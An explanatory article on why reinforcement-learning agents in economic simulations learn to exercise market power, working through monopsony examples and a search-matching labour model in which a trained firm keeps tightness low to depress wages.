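# How single reinforcement-learning agents in economic simulations learn to move the market instead of taking it as given

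## Price-taking, market power and learning agents

Economists who model a whole economy usually assume that each firm and household is too small to affect the wages and prices it faces. Each agent is therefore modelled as a price-taker, choosing its best action as if that action had no effect on wages, prices or other market conditions. Some researchers now build these models with agents that use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. Training does not in itself make an agent a price-taker. If the simulated wage falls when the agent hires less, and a lower wage raises its score, training tends to produce an agent that hires less. Such an agent is using market power, the ability to change a price or wage to its own advantage. Wages, employment and profits differ depending on whether agents take prices as given or use market power,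 so anyone who builds or interprets such a simulation needs to know which behaviour it has produced.

### Why small agents take prices as given

A competitive equilibrium is a state in which every agent chooses optimally as a price-taker and the resulting choices reproduce the market conditions they took as given. Optimal choices alone are not enough, because a firm can respond optimally to a wage at which the market does not clear. *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (Aumann, 1964) defines competitive equilibrium for a market in which people only exchange goods they already own. In that equilibrium, total supply of each good equals total demand, and no trader can use the value of his initial goods to buy a bundle he prefers to the one he ends up with.

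Aumann also pointed out that economists of his day assumed one trader's influence was negligible, yet used models with finitely many traders, where that influence cannot be exactly zero. He proposed a continuum of traders instead, one for each point on a line. Market totals then become integrals, and changing an integrand at a single point doesn't change the integral, so one trader's purchases have no effect on total demand. He warned that competitive equilibrium makes little economic sense without perfect competition, because one person's change of offer can upset the prices that everyone supposedly takes as given. For that reason, he excluded traders as large as General Motors.

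Actual economies are finite, and in a finite economy price-taking is generally not a consumer's best reply to everyone else. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, studied how much a single consumer could gain by abandoning it. As the number of consumers grows, this gain shrinks to zero if the economy grows by replication, adding copies of the same consumers, or if it approaches a limit at which equilibrium prices vary continuously with the make-up of the economy. The result does not guarantee this where a small change in the economy can make equilibrium prices jump.

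Both arguments depend on the number of firms in the market, and a simulation with one learning agent has only one. The economic model behind it may describe a continuum of firms, with the agent as their representative, but in the program the quantities the agent chooses are the market totals.

### One employer, worked through

*Labor Market Monopsony* (Kline, 2025) reports that for most of the past century labour economists approximated labour markets as competitive and assumed employers had to accept the market wage. The alternative is monopsony, or market power on the buying side, in which an employer lowers wages by hiring less. Equitable Growth's *A primer on monopsony power* explains that a price-taking employer can hire all the workers it wants at the market wage but none below it. To hire one more worker, a monopsonist must also raise the pay of all its other workers.

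A small example shows the difference exactly. Let L be the number of workers and w the wage. The last worker hired adds 20 − L to the value of output, so total output is worth 20L − L²/2. The labor supply curve is w = 2 + L.

A price-taking employer hires until the last worker's product equals the wage, 20 − L = w. Substituting the supply curve, w = 2 + L, gives 20 − L = 2 + L, so L = 9 and w = 11. Profit is 139.5 in output less 99 in wages, or 40.5. This is a competitive equilibrium because, at a wage of 11, the employer does best by hiring nine workers and nine workers are willing to work.

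A sole employer that takes the supply curve into account earns a profit of 20L − L²/2 − (2 + L)L, or 18L − 1.5L². Profit is highest where its slope, 18 − 3L, is zero, which is at L = 6. The wage is then 8 and profit is 54.

| Workers | Wage | Output | Wage bill | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11 | 139.5 | 99 | 40.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 128 | 80 | 48 |
| 7 | 9 | 115.5 | 63 | 52.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 102 | 48 | 54 |
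| 5 | 7 | 87.5 | 35 | 52.5 |

In the first step down, from nine workers to eight, the employer loses 11.5 in output and saves the departing worker's wage of 11, a net loss of 0.5. A price-taker would count only this loss and stay at nine. But the wage also drops from 11 to 10 for the remaining eight, which saves another 8, so profit rises by 7.5.

The outcome with six workers is the full-influence optimum, the best policy for an agent that fully accounts for its effect on market conditions. It is not a competitive equilibrium, because at a wage of 8 a price-taker would want twelve workers and only six would come.

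Workers lose more here than the employer gains. The amount they receive above the least they would have accepted falls by 22.5, from 40.5 to 18, while the employer's profit rises by 13.5. The remaining 9 goes to nobody. Textbooks conclude that monopsony generally makes firms too small. Kline cautions that this depends on why workers accept low wages, because a gap between product and wage can be fully efficient if it is caused only by the difficulty of searching for jobs.

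We can compare the example with real labour markets using the elasticity of labour supply to the firm, η, the percentage change in a firm's workforce when it changes its own wage by one per cent. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) defines monopsony power as a finite η. In the simplest case, the profit-maximising wage is η/(1 + η) times the last worker's product. With six workers, η is 8/6 and the product is 14, so the formula gives the example's wage of 8. Most estimates the paper reviews lie between 1 and 4, with a median around 2, so the invented employer has more power than the typical real one but is within the range. *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* (Naidu and Dube, 2024) illustrates the same evidence with a wage cut of 10 per cent, after which perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of workers would leave, whereas the competitive model predicts that eventually all of them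 would.

Caldwell and colleagues also distinguish having monopsony power from exercising it. If the law set a minimum wage of 11 in the example, hiring fewer than nine workers would no longer lower anyone's pay, so the employer would hire nine. The supply curve would still slope upward, and without the law the employer would go back to hiring six. The same distinction applies to simulations, where the builder's equations can give an agent power over the wage that it may or may not learn to use.

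### What a learning agent optimises

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook on reinforcement learning, sets out the standard framework. At each step an agent observes a state, such as the current wage and the size of its workforce, and chooses an action, such as how many workers to employ. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a reward and a new state. In an economic simulation the reward is often one period's profit. The agent learns by improving its policy, the rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

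The target of that improvement is the return, a weighted sum of all later rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the first reward after the action, R₂ is the one after that, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each period of delay. An agent with γ = 0 maximises only the next reward. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

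Many algorithms estimate an action's value by averaging the returns that have followed it. Others adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed. Either way, the algorithm credits the action with the whole return, whatever the cause. In the example, a learner that tries nine workers and then eight receives 40.5 and then 48. The extra 7.5 combines a loss of 0.5 at the old wage with a gain of 8 from the lower wage, but the learner receives only the sum. With enough trials, its estimates approach the profits in the table and it settles on six workers, without needing to know the supply curve or have any concept of a wage.

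In Sutton and Barto's notation, the environment is a function p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ and reward r given the present state s and action a. A price-taker behaves as if the part of that function governing wages and prices did not depend on a. Standard algorithms are designed to learn how outcomes depend on a, so price-taking would require an added restriction.

Price-taking is easy to omit when an economic model is adapted for reinforcement learning. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the two fields use the word "model" differently. An economist's model specifies preferences, beliefs, constraints and an equilibrium concept, while a reinforcement-learning model consists of a transition rule and a reward function. A programmer can copy every equation for output, wages and hiring correctly and still lose price-taking,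 because it is part of the equilibrium concept, which has no place in a reinforcement-learning model.

Foresight is not necessary for market power. In the example the wage responds within the same period, so even an agent with γ = 0 finds that six workers pay best. The discount factor becomes important when the market reacts slowly. Suppose the employer can hire any number of workers at the wage in force when a period begins, and that the wage then moves half of the way towards 2 + L before the next period. Hiring one more worker now raises the next wage by 1/2, the following one by 1/4, and so on. The best steady level of employment works out at

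L = 18 / (2 + γ/(2 − γ)).

With γ = 0 this gives nine workers, the competitive outcome, because the entire effect on wages comes after the only reward that counts. With γ = 0.5 it gives about 7.7, and with γ = 0.99 it gives just over six. Programmers often choose γ to keep training stable, but it can also determine how much market power an agent exercises.

### Replayed prices and closed loops

Whether an agent can influence the market depends on how the simulation produces prices. The simplest method replays a fixed series of prices, either historical or computed in advance. In a closed-loop simulation, market conditions respond to the agent's actions and in turn affect its rewards.

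*How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of simulating a financial market to test a trading strategy. In market replay, the simulated market does not substantially adapt to the strategy being tested, so a strategy whose orders would have moved the price can look better than it is. The alternative adds a population of background traders who take the current price into account, so the market as a whole reacts to the strategy. Its weakness is that nobody can be sure the artificial market is realistic.

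In the employer example, if the learner trains on a replayed constant wage of 11, cutting the workforce from nine to six lowers profit from 40.5 to 36, so it keeps nine workers. In a closed loop, where the wage responds to hiring, the same cut raises profit to 54. Replay prevents the learner from influencing the wage, but it does not guarantee a competitive equilibrium. If the recorded wage were 8, the learner would hire twelve workers, even though only six would accept that wage.

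Researchers accept the complications of a closed loop because many of their questions are about how a market responds. *PowerMarketJax* (2026), a suite of five simulated electricity markets for many learning agents, lets the agents' bids affect prices and which generators run. One proposed use is to reveal strategic incentives before a new market mechanism is introduced, which a replay of old prices could not do. However, the suite is a research benchmark with simplified networks and market rules, and what an agent learns about its influence is only as accurate as the simulated response. If the supply curve in the employer example were half as steep, w = 2 + L/2, the sole employer's best choice would be nine workers and the price-taking outcome would be twelve. Nine workers would then be a sign of market power, whereas on the original curve they are the competitive result. Interpreting an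 employment figure therefore requires computing the price-taking outcome for the same equations.

### What manipulation means

Manipulation here means a learned policy that gains from its own effect on market conditions. Economists have long used the word more neutrally than in everyday speech, where it suggests deceit. Postlewaite and Roberts, for example, wrote of a consumer "manipulating price formation" through non-competitive behaviour. In *From Individual Learning to Market Equilibrium*, Chen and Zhang (2025) apply the term "market manipulator" to a simulated firm that learned to hold down wages. They note that the agent had solved the problem its environment posed, which differed from the one in the economic model.

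An agent can meet this definition without intending to and without representing other market participants. The learner in the employer example keeps a list of average profits and picks the largest. The agent also doesn't have to reach the full-influence optimum. If it stops at seven workers, it earns 52.5, which captures most of the available gain, and that gain still comes through the wage. By contrast, an agent that hires six workers against a replayed wage of 11 has learned badly. Its low hiring looks like a monopsonist's, but it has no effect on the wage and costs the agent 4.5 in profit.

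## Computing the price-taking benchmark, and the over-hiring already in it

Finding the price-taking outcome took one line of algebra in the employer example. It takes longer in a model with job search, bargaining and time, and the builder should do it before training the agent. A reward curve that levels off shows only that the agent has stopped improving, which happens whether it takes prices as given or uses market power. Researchers can also usually defend more than one view of what a firm takes as given, and one who has already seen the agent's result can choose the view that fits it.

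Chen and Zhang, whose simulated firm learned to hold down wages, computed their benchmark without any learning, from the equations of the labour-market model in *Search, Concave Production, and Optimal Firm Size* (Smith, 1999). They chose parameters to match Japan. The benchmark firm takes market tightness as given, yet it employs workers who produce less than they earn. The reason for this over-hiring matters when comparing a learned policy with the benchmark.

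### The labour market in the model

The economy has many identical firms and a labour force of size one, so employment l and unemployment u = 1 − l are both fractions. Because the firms are identical, l is also the workforce of the representative firm. Output is f(l) = Al^α with α below 1, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. The last worker adds f′(l) = αAl^(α−1), the slope of this function.

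A firm cannot hire instantly. It posts v vacancies, each of which costs c per quarter, and waits for applicants. A matching function gives the total number of hires from the numbers of unemployed workers and vacancies. If both double, hires double, so the chance of filling any one vacancy depends only on market tightness θ, the ratio of vacancies to unemployed workers. Chen and Zhang write this chance as

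q(θ) = aθ^(−φ).

Vacancies stay open longer in a tighter market. An unemployed worker finds a job with probability θq(θ), which rises with tightness. Each quarter, a fraction λ (the separation rate) of existing jobs ends for reasons outside the model.

Firms and workers bargain over pay, and the result is the wage equation

w(l) = ηαAl^(α−1)/(ηα + 1 − η) + (1 − η)b + ηcθ.

Here η is the workers' bargaining power, between 0 and 1, and b is a worker's income while unemployed. The first term falls as the firm's workforce grows, because the last worker hired adds less output. The third term rises with tightness, because workers can hold out for higher pay when other jobs are easy to find.

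| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | productivity | 1 |
| α | exponent of the production function | 2/3 |
| a | matching efficiency | 0.471 |
| φ | sensitivity of q to tightness | 0.6 |
| λ | separation rate, per quarter | 0.0144 |
| r | interest rate, per quarter | 0.01 |
| η | workers' bargaining power | 0.6 |
| b | income while unemployed | 0.6 × wage |
| c | cost of a vacancy, per quarter | 0.268 |

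Most of these values come from earlier studies, several of them of Japan. Chen and Zhang set matching efficiency so that an unemployed worker finds a job with probability 0.426 per quarter, the rate in Japanese data. They set the vacancy cost last, choosing the value that makes equilibrium tightness equal the observed 0.78, so the benchmark's agreement with Japanese tightness is not evidence for the model. The agreement also holds only for this set of parameters. An earlier version of their paper used a vacancy cost of 0.273, and its benchmark tightness was 0.767.

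### Deriving the hiring condition

Let J(l) be the value of a firm with l workers, meaning its profit this quarter plus the discounted value of all later profits. If n is next quarter's workforce, the firm's problem is

J(l) = max over v of { f(l) − w(l)l − cv + J(n)/(1 + r) }, where n = (1 − λ)l + q(θ)v.

This is a Bellman equation, which splits a long-run problem into the present quarter and everything after it. The firm chooses v while treating θ as fixed.

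Start with the choice of vacancies. One more vacancy costs c now and brings q(θ) workers next quarter, each of whom adds J′(n) to the firm's value. The firm keeps posting until cost and discounted gain are equal:

c = q(θ)J′(n)/(1 + r), so J′(n) = (1 + r)c/q(θ).

Next, consider what one more worker adds to the value of a firm that already employs l:

J′(l) = f′(l) − w(l) − w′(l)l + (1 − λ)J′(n)/(1 + r).

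The worker produces f′ and earns w. The term −w′(l)l is a saving on pay, because w′ is negative and the wage falls slightly for all l workers. The last term is the worker's value next quarter, multiplied by the chance that the job survives. An extra worker may also change how many vacancies the firm posts, but a small change in v has no first-order effect on value when v is already optimal.

In a steady state the workforce is constant, so n = l and the two values of J′ are the same. Moving the last term to the left gives J′ × (r + λ)/(1 + r) = f′ − w − w′l. Replacing J′ with (1 + r)c/q(θ) leaves

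f′(l) − w(l) − w′(l)l = (r + λ)c/q(θ).

The left side is what one more worker adds to profit each quarter. On the right, c/q(θ) is the average cost of filling a job, and r + λ converts it into a quarterly charge that covers interest and the chance of losing the worker. The r comes from the discount factor 1/(1 + r). There is a separate dispute over whether a learning agent needs a further correction for discounting.

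Holding θ fixed matters at two points. In the first step, an extra vacancy yields q(θ) hires because q does not change when the firm posts more. In the second, w′ measures only the effect of the firm's own workforce on pay and leaves out the wage equation's last term, ηcθ. A firm that recognised its own effect on tightness would count two more costs of posting a vacancy, because doing so would make all its vacancies harder to fill and let all its workers bargain for higher pay.

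### Solving for the steady state

The hiring condition must hold along with two others. Hires must replace separations, λl = q(θ)v, and tightness must equal the ratio of vacancies to unemployed workers that the firms' choices produce, θ = v/(1 − l). This last requirement makes the outcome a competitive equilibrium.

A short program can find the benchmark by trying values of tightness, θ. Each value determines q, then l, then the wage, and the program compares the two sides of the hiring condition. At a tightness of 0.60, one more worker would add about 0.051 to quarterly profit while the hiring charge is 0.010, so firms would post more vacancies and tightness would rise. At 0.90, the extra worker would reduce profit by 0.013, so firms would post fewer. The two sides are equal at about 0.78.

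| Quantity | Steady state |
|---|---|
| Market tightness θ | 0.78 |
| Employment l | 0.967 |
| Unemployment u | 0.033 |
| Chance of filling a vacancy q | 0.547 |
| Vacancies v | 0.025 |
| Wage w | 0.831 |
| Profit per quarter | 0.168 |

Profit is 0.168, which is output of 0.978 less 0.803 in wages and 0.007 in vacancy costs. These figures can also be used to check the simulation code. If employment starts at 0.967 and the firm posts about 0.0255 vacancies every quarter, employment should stay constant and profit should be 0.168. If not, the code doesn't match the equations, and a trained agent's departure from the benchmark would mean little.

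### Workers who earn more than they produce

Substituting the steady state into the hiring condition shows what the last worker contributes. The figures in this breakdown are calculated from the published parameters, not quoted from Chen and Zhang.

| Part of the hiring condition | Amount per quarter |
|---|---|
| Last worker's product, f′ | 0.674 |
| Less the wage, w | −0.831 |
| Plus the saving on everyone's pay, −w′l | +0.169 |
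| Equals the hiring charge, (r + λ)c/q | 0.012 |

The last worker costs the firm 0.157 more than he produces. The firm employs him anyway because his presence lowers the bargained wage of the whole workforce, which saves 0.169 in total. This covers the loss and leaves 0.012 to pay for hiring. This small margin is enough because jobs in this calibration last about 69 quarters, or 17 years, on average.

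This is over-hiring. The firm employs workers beyond the point where the last one's product equals the wage, because a larger workforce lowers the wage each can bargain for. If the firm had to pay a fixed wage of 0.831 whatever its size, with tightness unchanged, it would stop hiring at a workforce of about 0.495, roughly half the benchmark level. The last worker's product would then be 0.843, enough to cover the wage and the hiring charge. Such a firm would not be in equilibrium, since half the labour force would be out of work and wages would fall, but the comparison shows how much of the firm's demand for labour at that wage depends on the wage reduction it gets from hiring more workers.

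Over-hiring also means that the benchmark need not be efficient. Chen and Zhang set the workers' bargaining power equal to φ to satisfy the Hosios condition, under which the standard search model produces the efficient amount of hiring. But *Does intra-firm bargaining matter for business cycle dynamics?* (Krause and Lubik, 2007) points out that bargaining inside a large firm changes that condition. A learned policy that differs from this benchmark therefore departs from price-taking behaviour, but a separate calculation is needed to tell whether it makes the economy better or worse off.

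### Why a larger workforce lowers the wage

The mechanism goes back to Stole and Zwiebel's *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (1996), which assumes that contracts cannot bind a firm and its employees to wages or employment. Either side can reopen negotiations before production starts, and the firm cannot bring in a replacement in time. Their earlier working paper, *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (1993), illustrates the consequence with a small example.

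A firm produces 6 with one worker and 7 with two, and each worker could earn 2 elsewhere. If the firm could hire at a wage of 2, it would employ one worker and make a profit of 4. With bargaining, a single worker and the firm evenly split the gain from working together. At a wage w, the worker gains w − 2 and the firm gains 6 − w, so the wage is 4 and the profit is 2.

Now suppose the firm employs two workers. If one quits, the firm loses 1 in output and saves his wage, w, but the remaining worker then bargains his own wage up to 4. The firm's gain from keeping the worker is therefore (1 − w) + (4 − w). Setting this equal to the worker's gain, w − 2, gives a wage of 7/3 and a profit of 7 − 14/3 = 7/3. The second worker adds only 1 to output and earns 7/3, but profit still rises from 2 to 7/3 because hiring him lowers the first worker's wage from 4 to 7/3.

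The firm would have earned 4 if it could hire at a fixed wage of 2, so over-hiring recovers only part of the profit it loses by bargaining. In a larger example, with output of 10√n and an outside wage of 1, Stole and Zwiebel calculate that a firm facing a fixed wage would hire 25 workers and earn 25, while a bargaining firm would hire 44 and earn about 22.

This result assumes diminishing returns and constant renegotiation of wages. With α = 1, every worker adds the same output, so the first term of Chen and Zhang's wage equation no longer depends on l and the saving disappears. Krause and Lubik call it crucial that long-term contracts do not protect existing workers' pay, since otherwise a new hire could not lower it.

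Smith applied the same idea to a market with search. The wage falls as a firm employs more labour, so each firm chooses an inefficiently large workforce. Smith also let firms enter freely, which can reverse the result for the whole economy. Fewer firms are likely to enter, which reduces total employment and vacancies even though each firm is too large. Chen and Zhang's steady-state equations contain no entry condition, so the number of firms in their benchmark is fixed and over-hiring raises total employment.

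### Disagreement over the size of the effect

Stole and Zwiebel described a sequence of negotiations that was supposed to pay each party its Shapley value, a standard division that credits each participant for what they add to the group. *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values* (Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio, 2018) identifies an error in the proof. In that sequence, workers who bargain early do better than those who bargain late, because giving an early worker another dollar leaves less to divide with the others and lowers their wages, so the raise costs the firm less than a dollar. The paper then constructs a different sequence, in which a worker who rejects the firm's offer goes to the back of the queue, and shows that it does yield the Shapley values.

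Firms over-hire under both sequences, but by different amounts. Brügemann and colleagues plot profits for a firm with the same production function as Chen and Zhang's, n^(2/3), and an outside wage of 0.4. Their formulas imply that the firm hires five workers if it faces a fixed wage, eight under the Shapley values and eleven under the original sequence. A firm hires more when it keeps less of the gains. Chen and Zhang's wage equation pays all workers alike, as the Shapley division does, but search theory doesn't establish which sequence real firms follow.

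Those examples leave out hiring costs. Without such costs, the firm in Stole and Zwiebel's model hires until the bargained wage falls to what workers could get elsewhere. Cahuc and Wasmer (2001), in *Labor Market Efficiency, Wages and Employment when Search Frictions Interact*, combined bargaining inside the firm with costly search and found that workers then keep some of the gains. The Japanese calibration fits this result, since its wage of 0.831 is above the unemployed income of about 0.50. Cahuc and Wasmer also found that employment above the efficient level is more common than in the standard search model. Cahuc, Marque and Wasmer (2008), in *A theory of wages and labor demand with intra-firm bargaining*, showed that a firm with several kinds of worker may employ too many of those with strong bargaining power and too few of those with weak bargaining power.

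Krause and Lubik measured the effect by solving a calibrated model twice. Unemployment was 8.5 per cent when firms anticipated how hiring changes pay and 10 per cent when they ignored it. Wages were higher when firms anticipated the change in pay, even though each firm was hiring to push its own wage down. One reason is that a worker who reduces the wage bill is worth more to the firm than his product alone, and he bargains for a share of that extra value. The other is that when all firms hire more, the labour market tightens, which strengthens every worker's bargaining position.

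The size of the effect depends on the parameters. When Krause and Lubik added imperfect competition among sellers, anticipating the wage effect raised employment by 3.7 per cent and wages by 30.6 per cent in their baseline. With much greater worker bargaining power, faster diminishing returns and less competition, the increases were 41 and 167 per cent.

Krause and Lubik mainly conclude that researchers studying business cycles can often ignore the effect. Output responded to shocks almost identically in both versions of the model, and unemployment, vacancies and tightness were only about 10 per cent less volatile when firms ignored the effect on pay. That conclusion does not carry over to a benchmark for a learning agent, because the comparison is then between steady-state levels of tightness, employment and wages, and those levels differed substantially between the two versions.

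### Which conditions the firm takes as given

The benchmark firm takes market tightness and workers' income while unemployed as given, but not its own wage, which it lowers by hiring more. Describing it as a firm that "takes the market as given" hides this distinction, which has large consequences. The table shows the equilibrium under four readings of that phrase. The first is Chen and Zhang's benchmark, and the other three are calculations from the same parameters.

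| What the firm treats as fixed | Tightness | Unemployment | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightness and unemployed income | 0.78 | 3.3% | 0.83 |
| Those two and its own wage, same wage equation | 0.03 | 10.5% | 0.69 |
| Those two and its own wage, wage equation rederived to match | 0.62 | 3.6% | 0.66 |
| Tightness only | 1.02 | 2.9% | 0.88 |

A builder would get the second row by freezing both the wage and tightness during training, then updating them until they settled. The wage equation still gives workers a share of the saving from an extra hire, but the firm no longer counts that saving when it decides whether to hire. Labour therefore looks too expensive, and vacancies almost vanish. The third row removes the inconsistency by using the wage equation that Krause and Lubik derive for firms that ignore the effect on pay, whose first term is ηαAl^(α−1). Tightness is then much closer to the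 published benchmark, although the wage is a fifth lower.

The last row concerns unemployed income, which Chen and Zhang set at 60 per cent of the wage. In the benchmark, this is 60 per cent of the going wage, which one firm cannot change. A program with a single firm has only one wage, and the natural way to code it is to recalculate unemployed income as 0.6 times that wage whenever the wage changes. Hiring then lowers pay both directly and by reducing what workers would receive if unemployed. The saving from one more worker rises from 0.169 to about 0.222, and the firm expands until tightness passes 1.

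A comparison between a learned policy and "the price-taking outcome" therefore needs a list of the variables the benchmark firm treats as fixed, and the training environment must match the benchmark on everything except the influence under study. Low tightness alone does not prove that an agent is exploiting its effect on the labour market, because a firm with no influence over tightness would produce the 0.03 in the second row if the builder had frozen its wage by mistake.

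## What the learning firm does when it can move the labour market

The benchmark firm takes market tightness as given. Chen and Zhang trained a reinforcement-learning agent with the same production function, wage equation and vacancy cost, but let tightness respond to the agent's own vacancies. The trained firm kept the labour market much slacker than the benchmark firm does and earned more.

### The uncorrected experiment

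Each step of the simulation is one quarter. The agent observes employment l and unemployment u, then chooses a number of vacancies v between 0 and 1. The program calculates tightness from the agent's own vacancies and employment, as v/(1 − l), and updates the workforce by the same rule as in the benchmark.

The firm's reward is its profit each quarter. Pay responds to labour market tightness at once, while new workers arrive a quarter later. Cutting vacancies therefore saves the firm money immediately, while its workforce shrinks slowly because only 1.44 per cent of jobs end each quarter.

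Chen and Zhang used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap, Hunt, Pritzel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*. One neural network (the actor) chooses an action, and a second (the critic) learns from stored experience to estimate the return that follows. The algorithm then adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. The discount factor was 0.99, almost exactly the benchmark firm's 1/(1 + r). Episodes lasted 200 steps, or 50 simulated years, and Chen and Zhang ran the whole experiment five times.

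The reward levelled off, and tightness settled near 0.1 instead of the benchmark's 0.78. Profit ended well above the benchmark's 0.168 per quarter. Poor training cannot explain this combination, because the agent earned more than the 0.168 it could have earned by posting the benchmark number of vacancies every quarter. It optimised successfully, but it solved a different problem from the benchmark firm's.

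### What changes in the hiring condition

To find the difference between the two problems, Chen and Zhang consider a firm that posts the same number of vacancies every quarter until employment settles. Hires then equal separations, so l = q(θ)v/λ. Write θ_v for the rise in tightness caused by an extra vacancy, w_θ for the rise in the wage caused by extra tightness, and q′ for the slope of q. Profit is highest when

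(f′ − w − w′l) × [q/λ + (v/λ)q′θ_v] = c + l w_θ θ_v.

The term in square brackets is the number of workers the firm eventually gains from an extra vacancy. The right side is what that vacancy costs each quarter.

For a firm that takes tightness as given, θ_v is zero. The condition shrinks to f′ − w − w′l = λc/q, which is the benchmark condition without its interest charge, since this calculation compares settled states and ignores discounting. For a firm that moves tightness, θ_v is positive and two terms appear:

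| Extra term | Sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| l w_θ θ_v, in the cost | Positive | A tighter market raises the pay of every worker the firm employs |
| (v/λ)q′θ_v, in the workers gained | Negative | A tighter market makes all the firm's vacancies harder to fill |

Both terms discourage hiring, and both are large. The next table evaluates them at the benchmark. Its figures, and the others in this section for wages and profits at a given tightness, are calculated from the published parameters. Chen and Zhang do not report them. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations keep unemployed income at 60 per cent of the current wage.

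| Effect of an extra vacancy at θ = 0.78 | Tightness fixed | Tightness responds |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per quarter | 0.27 | 10.5 |
| Workers eventually gained | 38 | 0.8 |
| Profit each extra worker must add per quarter | 0.007 | 13 |

If tightness is fixed, an extra vacancy kept open permanently brings in 0.547 workers a quarter, who stay for 69 quarters on average, so the workforce ends up larger by 38. But at the benchmark only 3.3 per cent of the labour force is unemployed and the firm employs everyone else, so it cannot gain many workers by advertising more. Most of the workers hired through a new vacancy would have been hired through its existing ones. The extra vacancy also raises pay for 97 per cent of the labour force. An extra worker at the benchmark would add about 0.07 to quarterly profit, which is enough to justify more hiring in the first column but far too little in the second.

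### From fewer vacancies to higher profit

To see how the gain arises, suppose the firm cuts its vacancies by about 6 per cent and keeps them at that level.

| Quantity | Benchmark | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | 0.0255 | 0.0238 |
| Tightness | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Chance of filling a vacancy | 0.547 | 0.583 |
| Employment | 0.967 | 0.966 |
| Wage | 0.830 | 0.814 |
| Output | 0.978 | 0.977 |
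| Wage bill | 0.803 | 0.786 |
| Profit | 0.168 | 0.185 |

Tightness falls by 10 per cent because there are fewer vacancies and slightly more people looking for work. Unemployed workers take longer to find a job, which weakens every employee's position in wage bargaining, and pay drops by 2 per cent. The firm loses very few workers because each remaining vacancy fills faster. Output falls by 0.001 and the wage bill by 0.017, so profit rises by about a tenth.

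The smaller workforce also puts some upward pressure on pay, because a firm with fewer workers pays each of them more. This is the same bargaining effect that causes over-hiring in the benchmark. In this example, it raises the wage by 0.0003, while the drop in tightness lowers it by 0.017.

### How far the firm should go

Further cuts eventually stop producing gains. The table shows the steady state at several levels of tightness. In its last column, the chance of filling a vacancy is capped at 1.

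| Tightness | Employment | Wage | Profit | Profit with q limited to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.967 | 0.83 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| 0.40 | 0.958 | 0.75 | 0.247 | 0.247 |
| 0.20 | 0.945 | 0.71 | 0.287 | 0.284 |
| 0.10 | 0.929 | 0.70 | 0.304 | 0.291 |
| 0.04 | 0.900 | 0.69 | 0.310 | 0.270 |
| 0.01 | 0.838 | 0.70 | 0.302 | 0.186 |

Under the published equations, a firm with full influence over the market earns its highest profit, about 0.310, at a tightness near 0.04. At that point tightness adds less than 0.01 to the wage, so lowering it further saves little. Doing so mainly reduces output, and the smaller workforce starts to push the wage back up.

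Profit stays within about 1 per cent of its maximum when tightness is between 0.02 and 0.08. At 0.1, where the agent settled, the firm already captures about 96 per cent of the gain available over the benchmark, so a learning algorithm has little reward to guide it closer to the maximum. The design of the actor may also make the search harder. Its output covers vacancies from 0 to 1, but the profitable choices lie in roughly the lowest hundredth of that range, where the function that limits the output responds weakly to changes in the network.

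Discounting does not account for the difference between 0.04 and 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the best steady tightness is slightly below 0.04. A lower discount factor would reduce hiring further, because the firm pays for a vacancy now and gets the worker later. An agent with γ = 0 would post no vacancies, even if it had no influence over the market. In the earlier one-employer example with a slow-moving wage, γ = 0 produced the competitive outcome. The effect of the discount factor therefore depends on whether the wage or the workforce adjusts first.

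The matching function is a more likely explanation. Chen and Zhang treat q(θ) as a probability, and their appendix assumes that it lies between 0 and 1, but the formula aθ^(−φ) exceeds 1 whenever tightness is below about 0.285. At a tightness of 0.1 it gives 1.88, so the firm would hire almost two workers per vacancy. The benchmark never reaches this region, so anyone who checks the code only at the benchmark would miss the problem. Bernstein, Richter and Throckmorton note in a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas paper that the usual reason for using a different matching function, proposed by den Haan and colleagues, is that it keeps the job-filling and job-finding rates between 0 and 1.

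If the program limits q to 1, very low tightness reduces profit because the firm can no longer make up for posting fewer vacancies by filling them faster. Profit then peaks at about 0.291, near a tightness of 0.11, which is very close to what the agent learned. Employment figures could be used to tell whether the program applied such a limit, since unemployment at a tightness of 0.1 is 7 per cent without it and nearly 13 per cent with it. In either case, the learned policy comes close to the highest profit available.

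Whether unemployed income is fixed or moves with the wage affects the size of the firm's gain more than its policy. Chen's *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Search-Matching Model of Labor Market Fluctuations* (2025) uses a closely related model and sets this income at 60 per cent of the steady-state wage, which suggests a fixed amount. If the income stays at its benchmark level, the wage at a tightness of 0.1 is 0.73 instead of 0.70, and profit is 0.27 instead of 0.30. The firm still does best with tightness at a small fraction of the benchmark, but it loses the extra saving that comes when lower pay also reduces what the unemployed receive.

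Much of the firm's gain comes directly out of wages. When tightness falls from the benchmark to 0.1, with no limit on q, the wage bill falls by 0.157 and profit rises by 0.136. The difference of 0.021 is lost production minus the saving on vacancies. The wage per worker falls by 16 per cent and unemployment more than doubles, but output falls by less than 3 per cent, so a builder who monitors only output could easily miss the change in the firm's behaviour.

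### Over-hiring or under-hiring

The introduction to Chen and Zhang's 2025 preprint gives "over-hiring to depress wages" as its example of an agent using its influence. But the preprint's experiment produced a tightness near 0.1, and according to the derivation, the agent reduces vacancies to lower tightness and pay. The later version, accepted by *Computational Economics*, corrects the phrase to "under-hiring to depress wages".

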